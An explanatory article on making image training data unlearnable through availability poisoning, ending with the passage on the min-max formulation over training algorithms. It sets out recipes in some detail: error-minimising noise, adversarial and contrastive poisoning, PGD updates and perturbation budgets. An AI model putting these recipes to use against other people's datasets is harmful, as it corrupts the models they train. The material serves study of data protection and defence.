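# Making training data unlearnable in the worst case over training algorithms: the min-max formulation of transferable data poisons

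## What does it mean to make training data unlearnable?

Unlearnable data is training data that someone has altered slightly before release, so that a machine-learning model trained on it does badly on unaltered data. Most of the research concerns labelled photographs. The altered pictures look like the originals to a person, and their labels are still correct. But a classifier trained on them can score almost perfectly on the altered pictures and get most unaltered ones wrong.

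The *poisoner* alters the data, and the *trainer* later collects it and trains a model on it. A *learner* is the complete training algorithm the trainer runs: the loss function, the random changes it makes to images during training, the network architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser. Papers use "availability attack", "availability poisoning" and "unlearnable examples" to mean much the same thing. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, trace the use of these methods to protect data back to a technique from 2021, and list later versions for text, audio and point clouds. The literature has grown quickly since then, and *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 works on unlearnable data and related methods. Its authors judge that many of the techniques fail under commonly used learning algorithms and augmentations, and that strong theoretical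 guarantees are missing.

### Neighbouring attacks, and who would want this one

Availability poisoning is a kind of data poisoning, which is any manipulation of training data meant to change the resulting model. It is meant to lower accuracy across the board. Targeted poisoning is meant to make the model misclassify one particular test image while otherwise working as usual. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, in some of the training images, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears in an input. A trainer who tests a new model on clean held-out images will therefore notice availability poisoning at once, but could easily miss a backdoor. The trainer can then try a different learner on the same data, so an availability poison that works against only one learner is of little use.

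Li and colleagues also distinguish unlearnable data from adversarial attacks and machine unlearning. Adversarial attacks alter the inputs to an already trained model. Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular data from a trained model, often to satisfy a privacy law.

Both attackers and data owners may want to poison training data. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (Liu, Backes and Zhang, 2023) points out that large training sets are often scraped from untrusted third parties, any of whom could tamper with the data they supply. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (Wang, Zhu and Gao, 2024) describes a publisher who alters selfies before releasing them on social media, so that a face dataset collected from them is useless. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) considers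 a social media company that wants to protect its users' privacy and keep the competitive advantage their data brings. Those two motives can conflict, and Li and colleagues list anti-competitive use among the ethical concerns.

Writers name the poisoner and the trainer differently depending on which side they sympathize with, but the mathematics is the same. Liu and colleagues call the poisoner the "adversary" and the trainer the "victim", while Zhang and colleagues call the poisoner the "defender" and the trainer the "adversary".

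### The setting

Write the clean training set as pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ its label. The poisoner picks a perturbation $\delta_i$ for every image and releases

$$\{(x_i+\delta_i,\; y_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}, \qquad \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The labels stay as they are. The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value, and the limit $\epsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*, which most papers set at 8/255.

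A digital colour image stores each pixel as three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. A budget of 8/255 lets a poisoner move each number up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the full range. An orange pixel with values (200, 120, 40) could then have a red value from 192 to 208, a green value from 112 to 128 and a blue value from 32 to 48, and it would still look the same orange next to the original. The poisoner's power comes from the number of values that can be adjusted independently, which is 3,072 for each 32 by 32 pixel image in CIFAR-10, the small ten-class benchmark used in most of this research. The choice of adjustments matters far more than their size. Fowl and colleagues found that random noise within the same budget only lowered a classifier's test accuracy to 90.52%, from 94.56% with clean data.

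Some methods use one perturbation for all images of a class instead of one per image. Liu and colleagues set these class-wise perturbations aside because a trainer can recover and remove them by averaging the images in a class.

The poisoner cannot change the data after releasing it and does not know which architecture, starting weights or training routine the trainer will use. The trainer sees only the poisoned images and can choose any of these freely, but Liu and colleagues explicitly require the learner to be competitive, meaning that it would produce a good model from clean data. Without this condition, the poisoner would succeed trivially against a learner that never learns anything. Success means low accuracy on clean test images, and random guessing on CIFAR-10 scores 10%. The poisoner wants accuracy to be low whichever learner the trainer picks, so this is a min-max problem in which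 the poisoner tries to minimize the highest accuracy that any learner in a set can reach.

Unlearnability also depends heavily on the assumption that the poisoner controls the whole training set. When Fowl and colleagues left a tenth of CIFAR-10 clean, a model trained on the mixture reached 85.34% accuracy, compared with 82.30% for one trained on the clean tenth alone. The poisoned images added little, as intended, but they didn't stop the model from learning from the clean ones. The method therefore offers less protection to an owner whose older, unprotected photographs are already in circulation.

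### How the trainer's learners work

In supervised learning, the trainer has a label for every image. A network $f_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ turns an image into a probability for each class. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so it is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and 2.3 when it is 10%. At each of many thousands of steps, training computes the gradient of this loss, which shows how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower it, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The trainer also applies random changes called augmentations, such as flipping and cropping the images, so that the network cannot simply memorise them.

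Contrastive learning does without labels until the very end. The best-known version is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced. From each of $N$ images in a batch the learner makes two *views* by random augmentation. Two views of the same image form a positive pair. A view and any of the $2(N-1)$ views that come from other images form a negative pair. The network maps every view to a vector $z$, and the loss for a positive pair $(i,j)$ is

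$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss falls when the two views of one image land close together and far from everything else.

The augmentations have to be much stronger than in supervised training. Chen and colleagues observed that two crops of one photograph usually have a similar mix of colours, so a network could match them by colour alone and learn nothing about the content. Random colour distortion prevents this.

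At this point the trainer has a network that produces features (vectors describing images) but no classifier. In *linear probing*, the trainer keeps the network fixed and uses labels to train a single linear layer on the features. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in a thousand classes, SimCLR with linear probing reached 76.5% accuracy. That matched a supervised ResNet-50, a widely used image network, though SimCLR needed a much wider version of the network. A trainer whose supervised model has failed therefore has a serious alternative. It matters to the poisoner which images the trainer uses for probing. Wang and colleagues assume that the trainer has only poisoned images at this stage too, whereas in some earlier work on poisoning contrastive learning, the trainer could probe with clean ones.

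Several relatives of SimCLR recur in the experiments:

- **MoCo**, from *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), keeps a queue of vectors from earlier batches to serve as negatives, and computes them with a second network whose parameters slowly follow those of the first.
- **BYOL**, from *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), has no negative pairs; one network learns to predict the features that a second network gives to another view of the same image.
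- **SimSiam**, from *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020), also drops the negatives and uses a single network for both views, but blocks the gradient on one side. Without that block all images collapse to the same vector, and accuracy on ImageNet goes from 67.7% to 0.1%.
- **Supervised contrastive learning**, from *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), uses labels from the start and treats all images of the same class in a batch as positives for one another.
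- **FixMatch**, from *FixMatch* (2020), is semi-supervised: it trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, using the model's own confident prediction on a weakly augmented image as the label for a strongly augmented copy.

Strictly speaking, BYOL and SimSiam contrast nothing, since they have no negatives. The poisoning literature counts them as contrastive learners anyway.

### Projected gradient descent

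Nearly every method of computing perturbations relies on the fact that a loss has a gradient with respect to the pixels as well as the parameters. The poisoner can keep a network as it is and ask how each pixel value should move to raise or lower the loss. The standard procedure for this is projected gradient descent (PGD). To lower the loss it repeats the update

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(\delta - \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L})\big).$$

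The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each value, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then returns any value outside the budget to the nearest edge of the budget. Suppose the step is a tenth of the budget, or 0.8 on the scale from 0 to 255, and more red would raise the loss. The red value of 200 in the orange pixel drops to 199.2, then to 198.4, and after ten steps in the same direction it reaches 192, where the projection stops it from dropping further. Changing the minus sign to a plus sign makes the rule raise the loss.

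PGD comes from work on adversarial examples, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as inputs that an attacker can push into a class of the attacker's choice, often with a minimal change. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as a refinement of the fast gradient sign method that takes many small steps instead of one large one. Madry and colleagues, who proposed PGD, argued that it comes close to the worst perturbation any gradient-based attacker could find, because, as *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts, runs from different random starting points keep ending at similarly high losses. But that argument applies to a fixed model. In poisoning, the model the poisoner wants to affect has not been trained yet, so PGD can only work on a stand-in that the poisoner trains, called the *surrogate model*.

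### Error-minimising noise

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, started from a simple thought: a network learns from an image only as long as the image produces some loss. If the perturbation already makes the loss tiny, there is little left to learn. Their objective has two minimisations in it,

$$\min_{\delta}\;\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),$$

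and the poisoner solves it by alternating between them:

1. Train the surrogate for ten updates on the images with their current perturbations.
2. Keep the surrogate fixed and run twenty steps of PGD on the perturbations, each a tenth of the budget, to lower the loss further.
3. Repeat until the surrogate misclassifies no more than 1% of the perturbed training images.

The method alternates between updating the surrogate and updating the noise because a surrogate that had already learned the clean images would have a loss close to zero from the start, leaving little for the noise to reduce. When the two develop together, the noise can become the easiest cue to the label, and the surrogate comes to rely on it before learning much about what cats or lorries look like. A trainer's network later takes the same shortcut, which fails on clean test images because they lack the noise. On CIFAR-10,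 the accuracy of a ResNet-18, a standard medium-sized image network, fell from 94.77% to 19.93%.

Huang and colleagues presented the method as protection for personal data and tested it on faces. Fowl and colleagues later repeated that experiment in a setting where only 50 people had protected their pictures and the other 10,525 had not. Error-minimising noise reduced recognition of the protected people from 86% to 16%, so here the owner needed control of all the pictures of the person concerned, but not of everybody's data.

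### Adversarial poisoning

Raising the loss seems a more natural way to do damage than lowering it, and Fowl and colleagues showed that loss-raising noise made separately for each image can work better than any other method then available. Months earlier, Huang and colleagues had concluded that such noise does not work.

Their recipe is also simpler. The poisoner trains a surrogate on clean images in the ordinary way and then leaves its parameters, $\theta^*$, alone. In the untargeted version PGD makes the surrogate as wrong as possible about the true label:

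$$\max_{\delta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The class-targeted version steers every image towards one particular wrong class $g(y_i)$:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),\,g(y_i)\big).$$

Here $g$ reshuffles the classes so that none stays in place. On CIFAR-10 it moves each class three places along the list, which sends cats to frogs and frogs to trucks. ("Targeted" refers only to this choice of class. The aim is still to lower accuracy on everything, unlike in targeted poisoning.) The poisoner then releases the perturbed pictures under their true labels, so a cat with frog features is still labeled "cat".

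With 250 steps of PGD, the untargeted poison cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.56% to 6.25%, which is worse than guessing. The poison was weaker with fewer optimisation steps, leaving accuracy at 16.53% with fifty and 76.35% with the one-step fast gradient sign method. The choice between untargeted and class-targeted poisons matters more on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. There the untargeted poison cut accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, while the class-targeted one cut it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that untargeted perturbations on ImageNet concentrate in a few wrong classes and so stop being informative about the label.

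A network that had learned nothing would score at chance, so a score below chance needs another explanation. Fowl and colleagues propose that the trainer's network learns real features but attaches them to the wrong labels. It finds frog features in pictures labelled "cat", so it classifies a clean frog as "cat". Their evidence is good. The trainer's networks fitted the poisoned images almost perfectly, at about 99.9%, and confused the same classes that the poisoner's surrogate had confused. When they replaced each label with the class that the surrogate assigned to the perturbed image, test accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. Even when they deleted all the cat pictures from a relabelled training set, the resulting network could still recognise clean cats, having seen only other things perturbed to resemble them. The two recipes therefore work differently, since error-minimising noise gives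 the network an easy cue that is absent at test time, while adversarial poisoning teaches it useful features with the wrong labels.

Fowl and colleagues also tested poisons made on a ResNet-18 against four other architectures, and none of the four got above 11% accuracy. All of those networks were trained with ordinary supervised learning, however, and Liu and colleagues found that poisons of both types lose much of their effect when the trainer uses contrastive learning.

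## Why can data poisoned against one algorithm still train another?

Contrastive learners can reach good accuracy on data that leaves a supervised model with very low accuracy, and supervised learners can do the same with data poisoned against contrastive learning. In the 2024 version of their paper, Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on several poisoned copies of CIFAR-10, using six learners for each copy. On the copy with error-minimising noise, ordinary supervised learning reached only 18.47% accuracy on clean test images, while SimCLR reached 88.81%, about two points below its accuracy when trained on clean data.

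| Training data | Supervised | Supervised contrastive | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.59 | 94.75 | 91.18 | 92.00 | 91.43 | 90.59 |
| Error-minimising noise | 18.47 | 89.04 | 88.81 | 89.31 | 89.34 | 88.90 |
| Class-targeted adversarial poisoning | 6.94 | 60.62 | 75.33 | 76.66 | 75.96 | 75.17 |
| Contrastive poisoning (SimCLR) | 93.80 | 94.21 | 38.70 | 87.34 | 78.68 | 39.06 |
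| Contrastive poisoning (BYOL) | 93.72 | 94.07 | 47.17 | 53.79 | 38.41 | 33.01 |
| Contrastive poisoning (MoCo) | 93.46 | 93.94 | 44.87 | 72.81 | 44.83 | 50.18 |

Contrastive poisoning is error-minimising noise computed for a contrastive loss instead of a supervised one, and each version is named after the learner used to make it. The SimCLR version cut SimCLR's accuracy to 38.70% but left supervised learning at 93.80%, about the same as on clean data. It also left BYOL at 87.34%, so a poison can fail to transfer even from one contrastive learner to another. The BYOL version did more damage to MoCo and SimSiam than to BYOL.

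Changing the architecture matters much less. In *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, He, Zha and Katabi (2022) made poisons with SimCLR on a ResNet-18, then ran SimCLR on the poisoned data with five different networks. All five reached accuracies between 35.1% and 49.1%, so the obstacle to transfer must lie mostly in the loss and the augmentations.

### Transfer between simpler models

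Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) had studied the problem earlier, on much simpler classifiers, in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. They poisoned support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge classifiers trained to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. Their attacker could add up to 125 visibly altered images to 500 clean ones, whereas the makers of unlearnable data alter every image slightly.

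They explained transfer by comparing gradients. Let $\nabla L$ be the gradient of the trainer's loss on clean validation data with respect to the pixels of a poison image, taking into account that the model retrains on that image. Let $\nabla \hat L$ be the same gradient for the surrogate. The poisoner can only follow $\nabla\hat L$. If the perturbation is small, the damage to the trainer's model, as a fraction of what the poisoner could have done with full knowledge of it, is roughly the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

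$$R = \frac{\nabla \hat L^{\top}\,\nabla L}{\|\nabla \hat L\|_2\,\|\nabla L\|_2}.$$

To a first approximation, a poison made on the surrogate works as well as one made directly on the trainer's model when $R$ is 1, and does nothing when $R$ is 0. In the experiments, poisons transferred better between models with well-aligned gradients, and the best surrogates were usually about as complex as the trainer's model. In a few cases, a poison made on a surrogate did more harm than one made directly on the trainer's model, which Demontis and colleagues attribute to the surrogate's smoother loss being easier to optimise.

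Random forests proved quite robust, as did neural networks when the surrogate was a simple linear model. Demontis and colleagues suggested that such flexible models can fit a few odd images without changing their predictions for the rest. At the time, they considered efficient availability poisoning of neural networks an open problem. The cosine explains only in general terms why a poison transfers or fails. It doesn't show which property of a contrastive learner makes supervised noise useless.

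### The shortcut explanation

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) fitted a linear classifier, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixel values, to the perturbations alone from several kinds of poison, giving each perturbation the label of its image. It correctly classified 100% of the error-minimising perturbations, 100% of the class-targeted adversarial ones and 91.5% of the untargeted ones. The same kind of classifier fit only 49.9% of the clean CIFAR-10 images.

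The perturbations are thus almost *linearly separable*, meaning flat boundaries in pixel space can divide nearly all of them by class. A supervised network can therefore easily use the noise as a shortcut.

All this could have been a side effect of how people make poisons, so Yu and colleagues also tried the reverse. They generated separable noise from scratch, without looking at any image or training any surrogate:

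1. Assign each class to a different corner of a high-dimensional cube and draw random points around that corner, one for each image in the class.
2. Turn every coordinate of a point into a uniform block of 8 by 8 pixels, and put the blocks together into a picture.
3. Scale the picture down until it is imperceptible and add it to the image.

Making the noise took under three seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise. A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned data scored 13.54%, compared with 19.93% for error-minimising noise, which is good evidence that separable noise is enough to poison a supervised model. The blocks were essential, however, because when Yu and colleagues let the noise vary freely from pixel to pixel, ordinary random cropping and flipping kept test accuracy high. So even separable noise works only if it survives the trainer's augmentations.

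Linear separability may not be necessary, though. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, point to an effective poison whose noise is even harder to separate linearly than clean images. They also judge adversarial poisons to be poorly separable, contrary to what Yu and colleagues measured. And they object that linear classifiers trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 still classify more than 30% of clean images correctly, while deep networks can fall to 10%. If the noise were only a linear cue, linear classifiers should be harmed at least as much.

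Zhu and colleagues propose that effective poisons work by lowering the mutual information between a network's features for clean images and its features for poisoned ones. Mutual information measures how much one set of features reveals about the other. Across the poisons they compared, larger drops in mutual information were associated with larger drops in accuracy (rank correlation 0.78). This correlation is less direct evidence than the synthetic noise, which Yu and colleagues designed only to be separable. The shortcut explanation still fits error-minimising noise well, and it also predicts how a trainer could defeat that noise.

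### How augmentations remove the shortcut

Contrastive training uses strong augmentations, including conversion to greyscale and colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. These augmentations can overwhelm a perturbation of 8/255. If colour jitter darkens an image by 20%, a pixel value of 200 drops by 40, five times the perturbation's limit of 8.

Greyscale can cancel a colour cue altogether. The usual conversion replaces the three colour values by

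$$0.299\,R + 0.587\,G + 0.114\,B.$$

If the noise on every cat picture raises red by 8 and lowers green by 4, the grey value changes by only $0.299\times 8 - 0.587\times 4$, or about 0.04, so converting the pictures to grayscale removes the cue.

A faint tint doesn't help a network match a grey view of an image with a coloured one, so a network trained with SimCLR learns to ignore tints. Its features then contain little of the noise, so a linear classifier later trained on them with labels has little of it to learn.

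Contrastive learning also ignores labels during most of its training, so a cue to the label is useless to it. That may contribute to its success on poisoned data, but it can't be the main reason, because supervised contrastive learning uses labels from the start and still reached 89.04% accuracy on error-minimising noise. Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of colour by converting the poisoned images to greyscale and training an ordinary supervised model on them. Its accuracy rose from 18.47% to 91.09%, close to the 92.97% it reached on clean greyscale images.

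Other augmentations do much less against the same noise. Yu and colleagues found that Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image, left a supervised ResNet-18 at 18.9% accuracy. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, raised accuracy to 57.4%.

Wang and colleagues computed error-minimising noise while strongly augmenting the surrogate's training images, so that the noise had to work despite the augmentation. They then trained SimCLR on the poisoned data. SimCLR reached 83.5% accuracy when the noise was made without strong augmentation, 58.7% when it was made with greyscale alone, 79.4% with colour jitter alone, and 88.7% with strong cropping alone. Greyscale therefore seems to be SimCLR's main protection against this kind of noise.

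By contrast, greyscale hardly helped against adversarial poisoning. The accuracy of a supervised model trained on the class-targeted version rose only from 6.94% to 9.97%. Greyscale also made almost no difference to the poisoner, as Wang and colleagues got 52.0% with greyscale alone and 52.3% without any strong augmentation. Since these perturbations contain useful features of another class, they probably depend less on faint tints that an augmentation can remove. This would also explain why adversarial poisoning does at least some damage to contrastive learners, although papers disagree about how much. On the class-targeted version, Wang and colleagues report 48.4% accuracy for SimCLR, while Liu and colleagues report 75.33%.

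### Contrastive poisoning

If a poisoner knows that the trainer will use contrastive learning, the obvious thing to do is to minimise the contrastive loss directly. This is what He and colleagues did, with the objective

$$\min_{\delta}\;\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}\big(f_\theta;\{x_i+\delta_i\}_{i=1}^{B}\big)\Big], \qquad \|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}$ is the loss of SimCLR, MoCo or BYOL on a batch of $B$ images. No label $y_i$ appears anywhere in it. To compute the loss, the poisoner only has to know which views come from the same image, and the poisoner made the views. An owner could therefore protect a large collection of photographs that nobody has sorted into classes.

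The procedure alternates in the same way as the supervised one:

1. Update the network 100 times on images with their current perturbations.
2. Keep the network fixed, draw 100 batches of images, and improve the perturbations in each by five steps of PGD.
3. Repeat the whole cycle 600 times.

The gradient has to pass back through the augmentations to reach the original pixels, and it can because all the standard augmentations are differentiable. If an augmentation multiplies a pixel value by 0.8, for instance, it also multiplies the gradient passing back through it by 0.8.

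MoCo and BYOL add another complication because ordinary training sends no gradient through their second network. He et al. let the gradient flow through both networks when updating the noise, which lowered MoCo's accuracy from 74.8% to 55.1% and BYOL's from 79.9% to 59.6%.

The second network may also explain the poor transfer from SimCLR. To poison MoCo or BYOL, the noise has to make two views match after they pass through different networks, and noise made with SimCLR wasn't optimized for that. In tests by He and colleagues, such noise cut SimCLR's accuracy from 91.8% to 44.9% but left MoCo at 82.0% and BYOL at 85.4%. Noise made with MoCo transferred better, reducing SimCLR's accuracy to 54.9%.

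Class-wise noise, which is the same for every image in a class, transfers even better. When He and colleagues made it with BYOL, all three contrastive learners scored around 60%, and supervised learning scored about 10% because the noise is also a perfect cue to the label. But this version needs labels, and a trainer can easily remove the noise. The table at the start of this section covers only perturbations made separately for each image. Even for those, results conflict on whether they fail against supervised learning. With a version made using BYOL, Wang and colleagues measured 11.0%, while Liu and colleagues measured 93.72%.

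Contrastive poisons can also make a partly clean dataset worse. When He and colleagues trained SimCLR on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 alone, it reached 70.6% accuracy, but when they added the other nine tenths, poisoned, it reached only 59.1%. Adding adversarially poisoned images to a clean tenth, however, had slightly improved a supervised model.

### Alignment and uniformity

Contrastive noise gives the network a different kind of cue, and two properties of the features help to describe it. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, start from the fact that contrastive learners usually scale every feature vector to length one, so that all features lie on the surface of a sphere. Good features should then be *aligned*, with the two views of an image close together, and *uniform*, with the features of different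 images spread evenly over the sphere. Both properties have a loss, and lower is better:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim p_{\mathrm{pos}}}\big[\|f(u)-f(v)\|_2^{\alpha}\big],$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{uniform}} = \log\,\mathbb{E}_{u,v\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}\big[e^{-t\|f(u)-f(v)\|_2^{2}}\big].$$

In the alignment loss, $u$ and $v$ are two views of the same image, while in the uniformity loss they are independent draws from the data. The constants $\alpha$ and $t$ are usually both 2. Two features at the same point then contribute $e^0=1$ to the average in the uniformity loss, while two at opposite points of the sphere contribute $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003, so crowding features together raises the loss.

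Neither alignment nor uniformity is enough by itself. A network that maps every image to a single point has perfect alignment but is useless, and only the uniformity loss penalizes it.

The difference $f(u)-f(v)$ is essential to the uniformity loss. Liu and colleagues print the formula with only $\|f(x)\|_2^2$ in the exponent, presumably by mistake. If features have length one, that expression equals $-t$ for every network.

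Wang and Isola proved that the contrastive loss rewards exactly these two properties when there are many negatives. As their number $M$ grows, the loss minus $\log M$ approaches

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim p_{\mathrm{pos}}}\big[f(u)^{\top}f(v)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{u\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}\, e^{f(v)^{\top}f(u)/\tau}\Big].$$

The first term is lowest only when the two views of every image have identical features. The second is lowest when the features cover the sphere evenly, provided some network can produce such features.

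He et al. tracked both properties while SimCLR trained on their poisoned data, and found that the noise mainly affects alignment. The distance between the features of two views of the same image was always close to zero for poisoned images, but could be as large as one for clean images. The network had learned to match views by their noise rather than their content.

This noise isn't linearly separable by class, which fits with its weakness against supervised learning. It helps the network recognise two views of the same photograph, but is little help in deciding whether the photograph shows a cat. A poisoner who doesn't know which learner the trainer will use needs perturbations that provide cues for both tasks within the same budget.

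### Why the linear probe fails on clean images

Wang and colleagues turned this observation into a measurement and applied it to 16 attacks. For each one they trained SimCLR on the poisoned dataset $\mathcal{D}'$ and computed both losses, first on the clean dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and then on the poisoned one. The differences are the *alignment gap* and the *uniformity gap*:

$$\mathcal{AG}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}(\mathcal{D})-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}(\mathcal{D}'),\qquad \mathcal{UG}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{uniform}}(\mathcal{D})-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{uniform}}(\mathcal{D}').$$

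The alignment gap is large when the two views of a clean image end up further apart than those of a poisoned image, and the uniformity gap is large when clean images crowd together on the sphere more than poisoned ones do. With error-minimising noise, the alignment gap was 0.05, the uniformity gap was 0.03, and SimCLR reached 89.0% accuracy. With contrastive poisoning, the gaps were 0.55 and 0.87, and SimCLR reached 38.7%. Across all 16 attacks, SimCLR's accuracy correlated with both the alignment gap (−0.82) and the uniformity gap (−0.88).

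These correlations arise mostly because the attacks fall into two groups. Ten had gaps of 0.13 or less and left SimCLR's accuracy above 86%, while the other six had larger gaps and left it below 50%. Within the group of six, the correlation with the uniformity gap is only about −0.2. One adversarial method with gaps of only 0.24 and 0.25 left SimCLR at 37.3%, slightly lower than contrastive poisoning did. The gaps are therefore useful for predicting whether a poison works against SimCLR, but poor for ranking the poisons that do.

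The gaps matter because of linear probing. If the trainer has only poisoned images, the linear classifier learns boundaries between the classes of *poisoned* features. It may separate them very well, since flat boundaries can easily divide classes that form tight clusters on a sphere. When the gaps are small, clean images probably have similar features to poisoned ones and fall on the correct side of the same boundaries. When the gaps are large, clean features have a different distribution, and boundaries that fit the poisoned features no longer separate the clean classes. (A small gap is no guarantee of similarity, because two sets of features can be equally aligned and equally uniform and still occupy different parts of the sphere.)

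Fitting the classifier to clean images instead recovers only part of the lost accuracy, because the poison has damaged the features themselves. He and colleagues trained SimCLR on poisoned CIFAR-10, then fitted and tested the linear classifier on clean images from STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. The classifier reached 43.1% accuracy, compared with 78.2% when the features were learned from clean CIFAR-10.

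## How is the worst case over learners written as a min-max problem?

The simplest version of the problem has a trainer with two options, supervised learning and contrastive learning. Wang and colleagues wrote it down in February 2024, in a paper that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, accepted the same year:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathbf{1}(f_\delta(x)=y)\big],\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathbf{1}(h_\delta\circ g_\delta(x)=y)\big]\Big)$$

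subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
f_\delta &\in \arg\min_{f}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_c}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SL}}(x+\delta(x,y),\,y;\,f)\big],\\
g_\delta &\in \arg\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_c}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}(x+\delta(x,y);\,g)\big],\\
h_\delta &\in \arg\min_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_c}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SL}}(x+\delta(x,y),\,y;\,h\circ g_\delta)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

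The symbols mean the following:

- $\delta$ is the poison, a rule that gives each training image $x$ with label $y$ its own perturbation within the budget.
- $\mathcal{D}_c$ is the clean training set, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution it came from. For CIFAR-10, $\mathcal{D}_c$ has 50,000 images, and 10,000 clean test images stand in for $\mathcal{D}$.
- $f_\delta$ is the supervised classifier. The poison affects it only through training, which is why $\delta$ appears as a subscript.
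- $g_\delta$ is the network that contrastive learning produces, and $h_\delta\circ g_\delta$ is that network with the linear classifier $h_\delta$ applied to its features.
- $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong, so its average over $\mathcal{D}$ is the accuracy on clean images.

The constraints describe training, and every loss in them is measured on poisoned images, while the two accuracies in the objective are measured on clean images. The poison $\delta$ can do harm only because a low loss on poisoned images does not guarantee high accuracy on clean ones.

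The third and last constraint is the linear probe. It contains the finished network $g_\delta$, so the trainer has to solve the second constraint first. Wang and colleagues also tried fitting the linear classifier to clean images, and found that contrastive poisoning worked about as well as before, while adversarial poisoning lost some of its effect. In the formula, a trainer who has some clean labelled images is therefore a different learner, even if the rest of the training is the same.

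### From two learners to K

Liu and colleagues extended the formula to any number of learners in the June 2024 version of their paper, and credited Wang and colleagues for it. If learner $k$ has training loss $\mathcal{L}_k$ and ends up with parameters $\theta_k$, the problem is

$$\min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}\;\max_{k\in\{1,\dots,K\}}\;A_k(\delta),\qquad A_k(\delta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathbf{1}(f_{\theta_k}(x)=y)\big],$$

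$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta_k\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}_k(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i;\,\theta)\quad\text{and}\quad\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

For a contrastive learner, the line with $\mathcal{L}_k$ is shorthand for both stages of training.

A poison's score is the highest accuracy that any of the $K$ learners reaches on clean images when all of them are trained on the same poisoned images. A poison that leaves three learners at 20%, 35% and 60% scores 60%. A poison that leaves all three at 45% has a better (lower) score, although it does less damage to the first two.

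This way of scoring attacks slightly predates the formula. The first version of Liu and colleagues' paper, from October 2023, already listed the accuracy of the most successful learner for each attack. They labelled that column "Best" in 2023 and "Worst" in 2024, but the quantity is the same because the best result for the trainer is the worst for the poisoner.

The symbol $\in$ in the constraints leaves open which parameters training produces. A neural network has many parameter settings with almost the same training loss, and some may classify clean images better than others. The random starting weights and the order of the images determine which setting the trainer gets. Wang and colleagues handle this by averaging over three training runs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For one of their own attacks on CIFAR-10, they report a worst case of 58.6%, slightly above the highest of the five averaged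 accuracies, 58.2%. That would happen if they took the maximum within each run before averaging.

### The poisoner moves first

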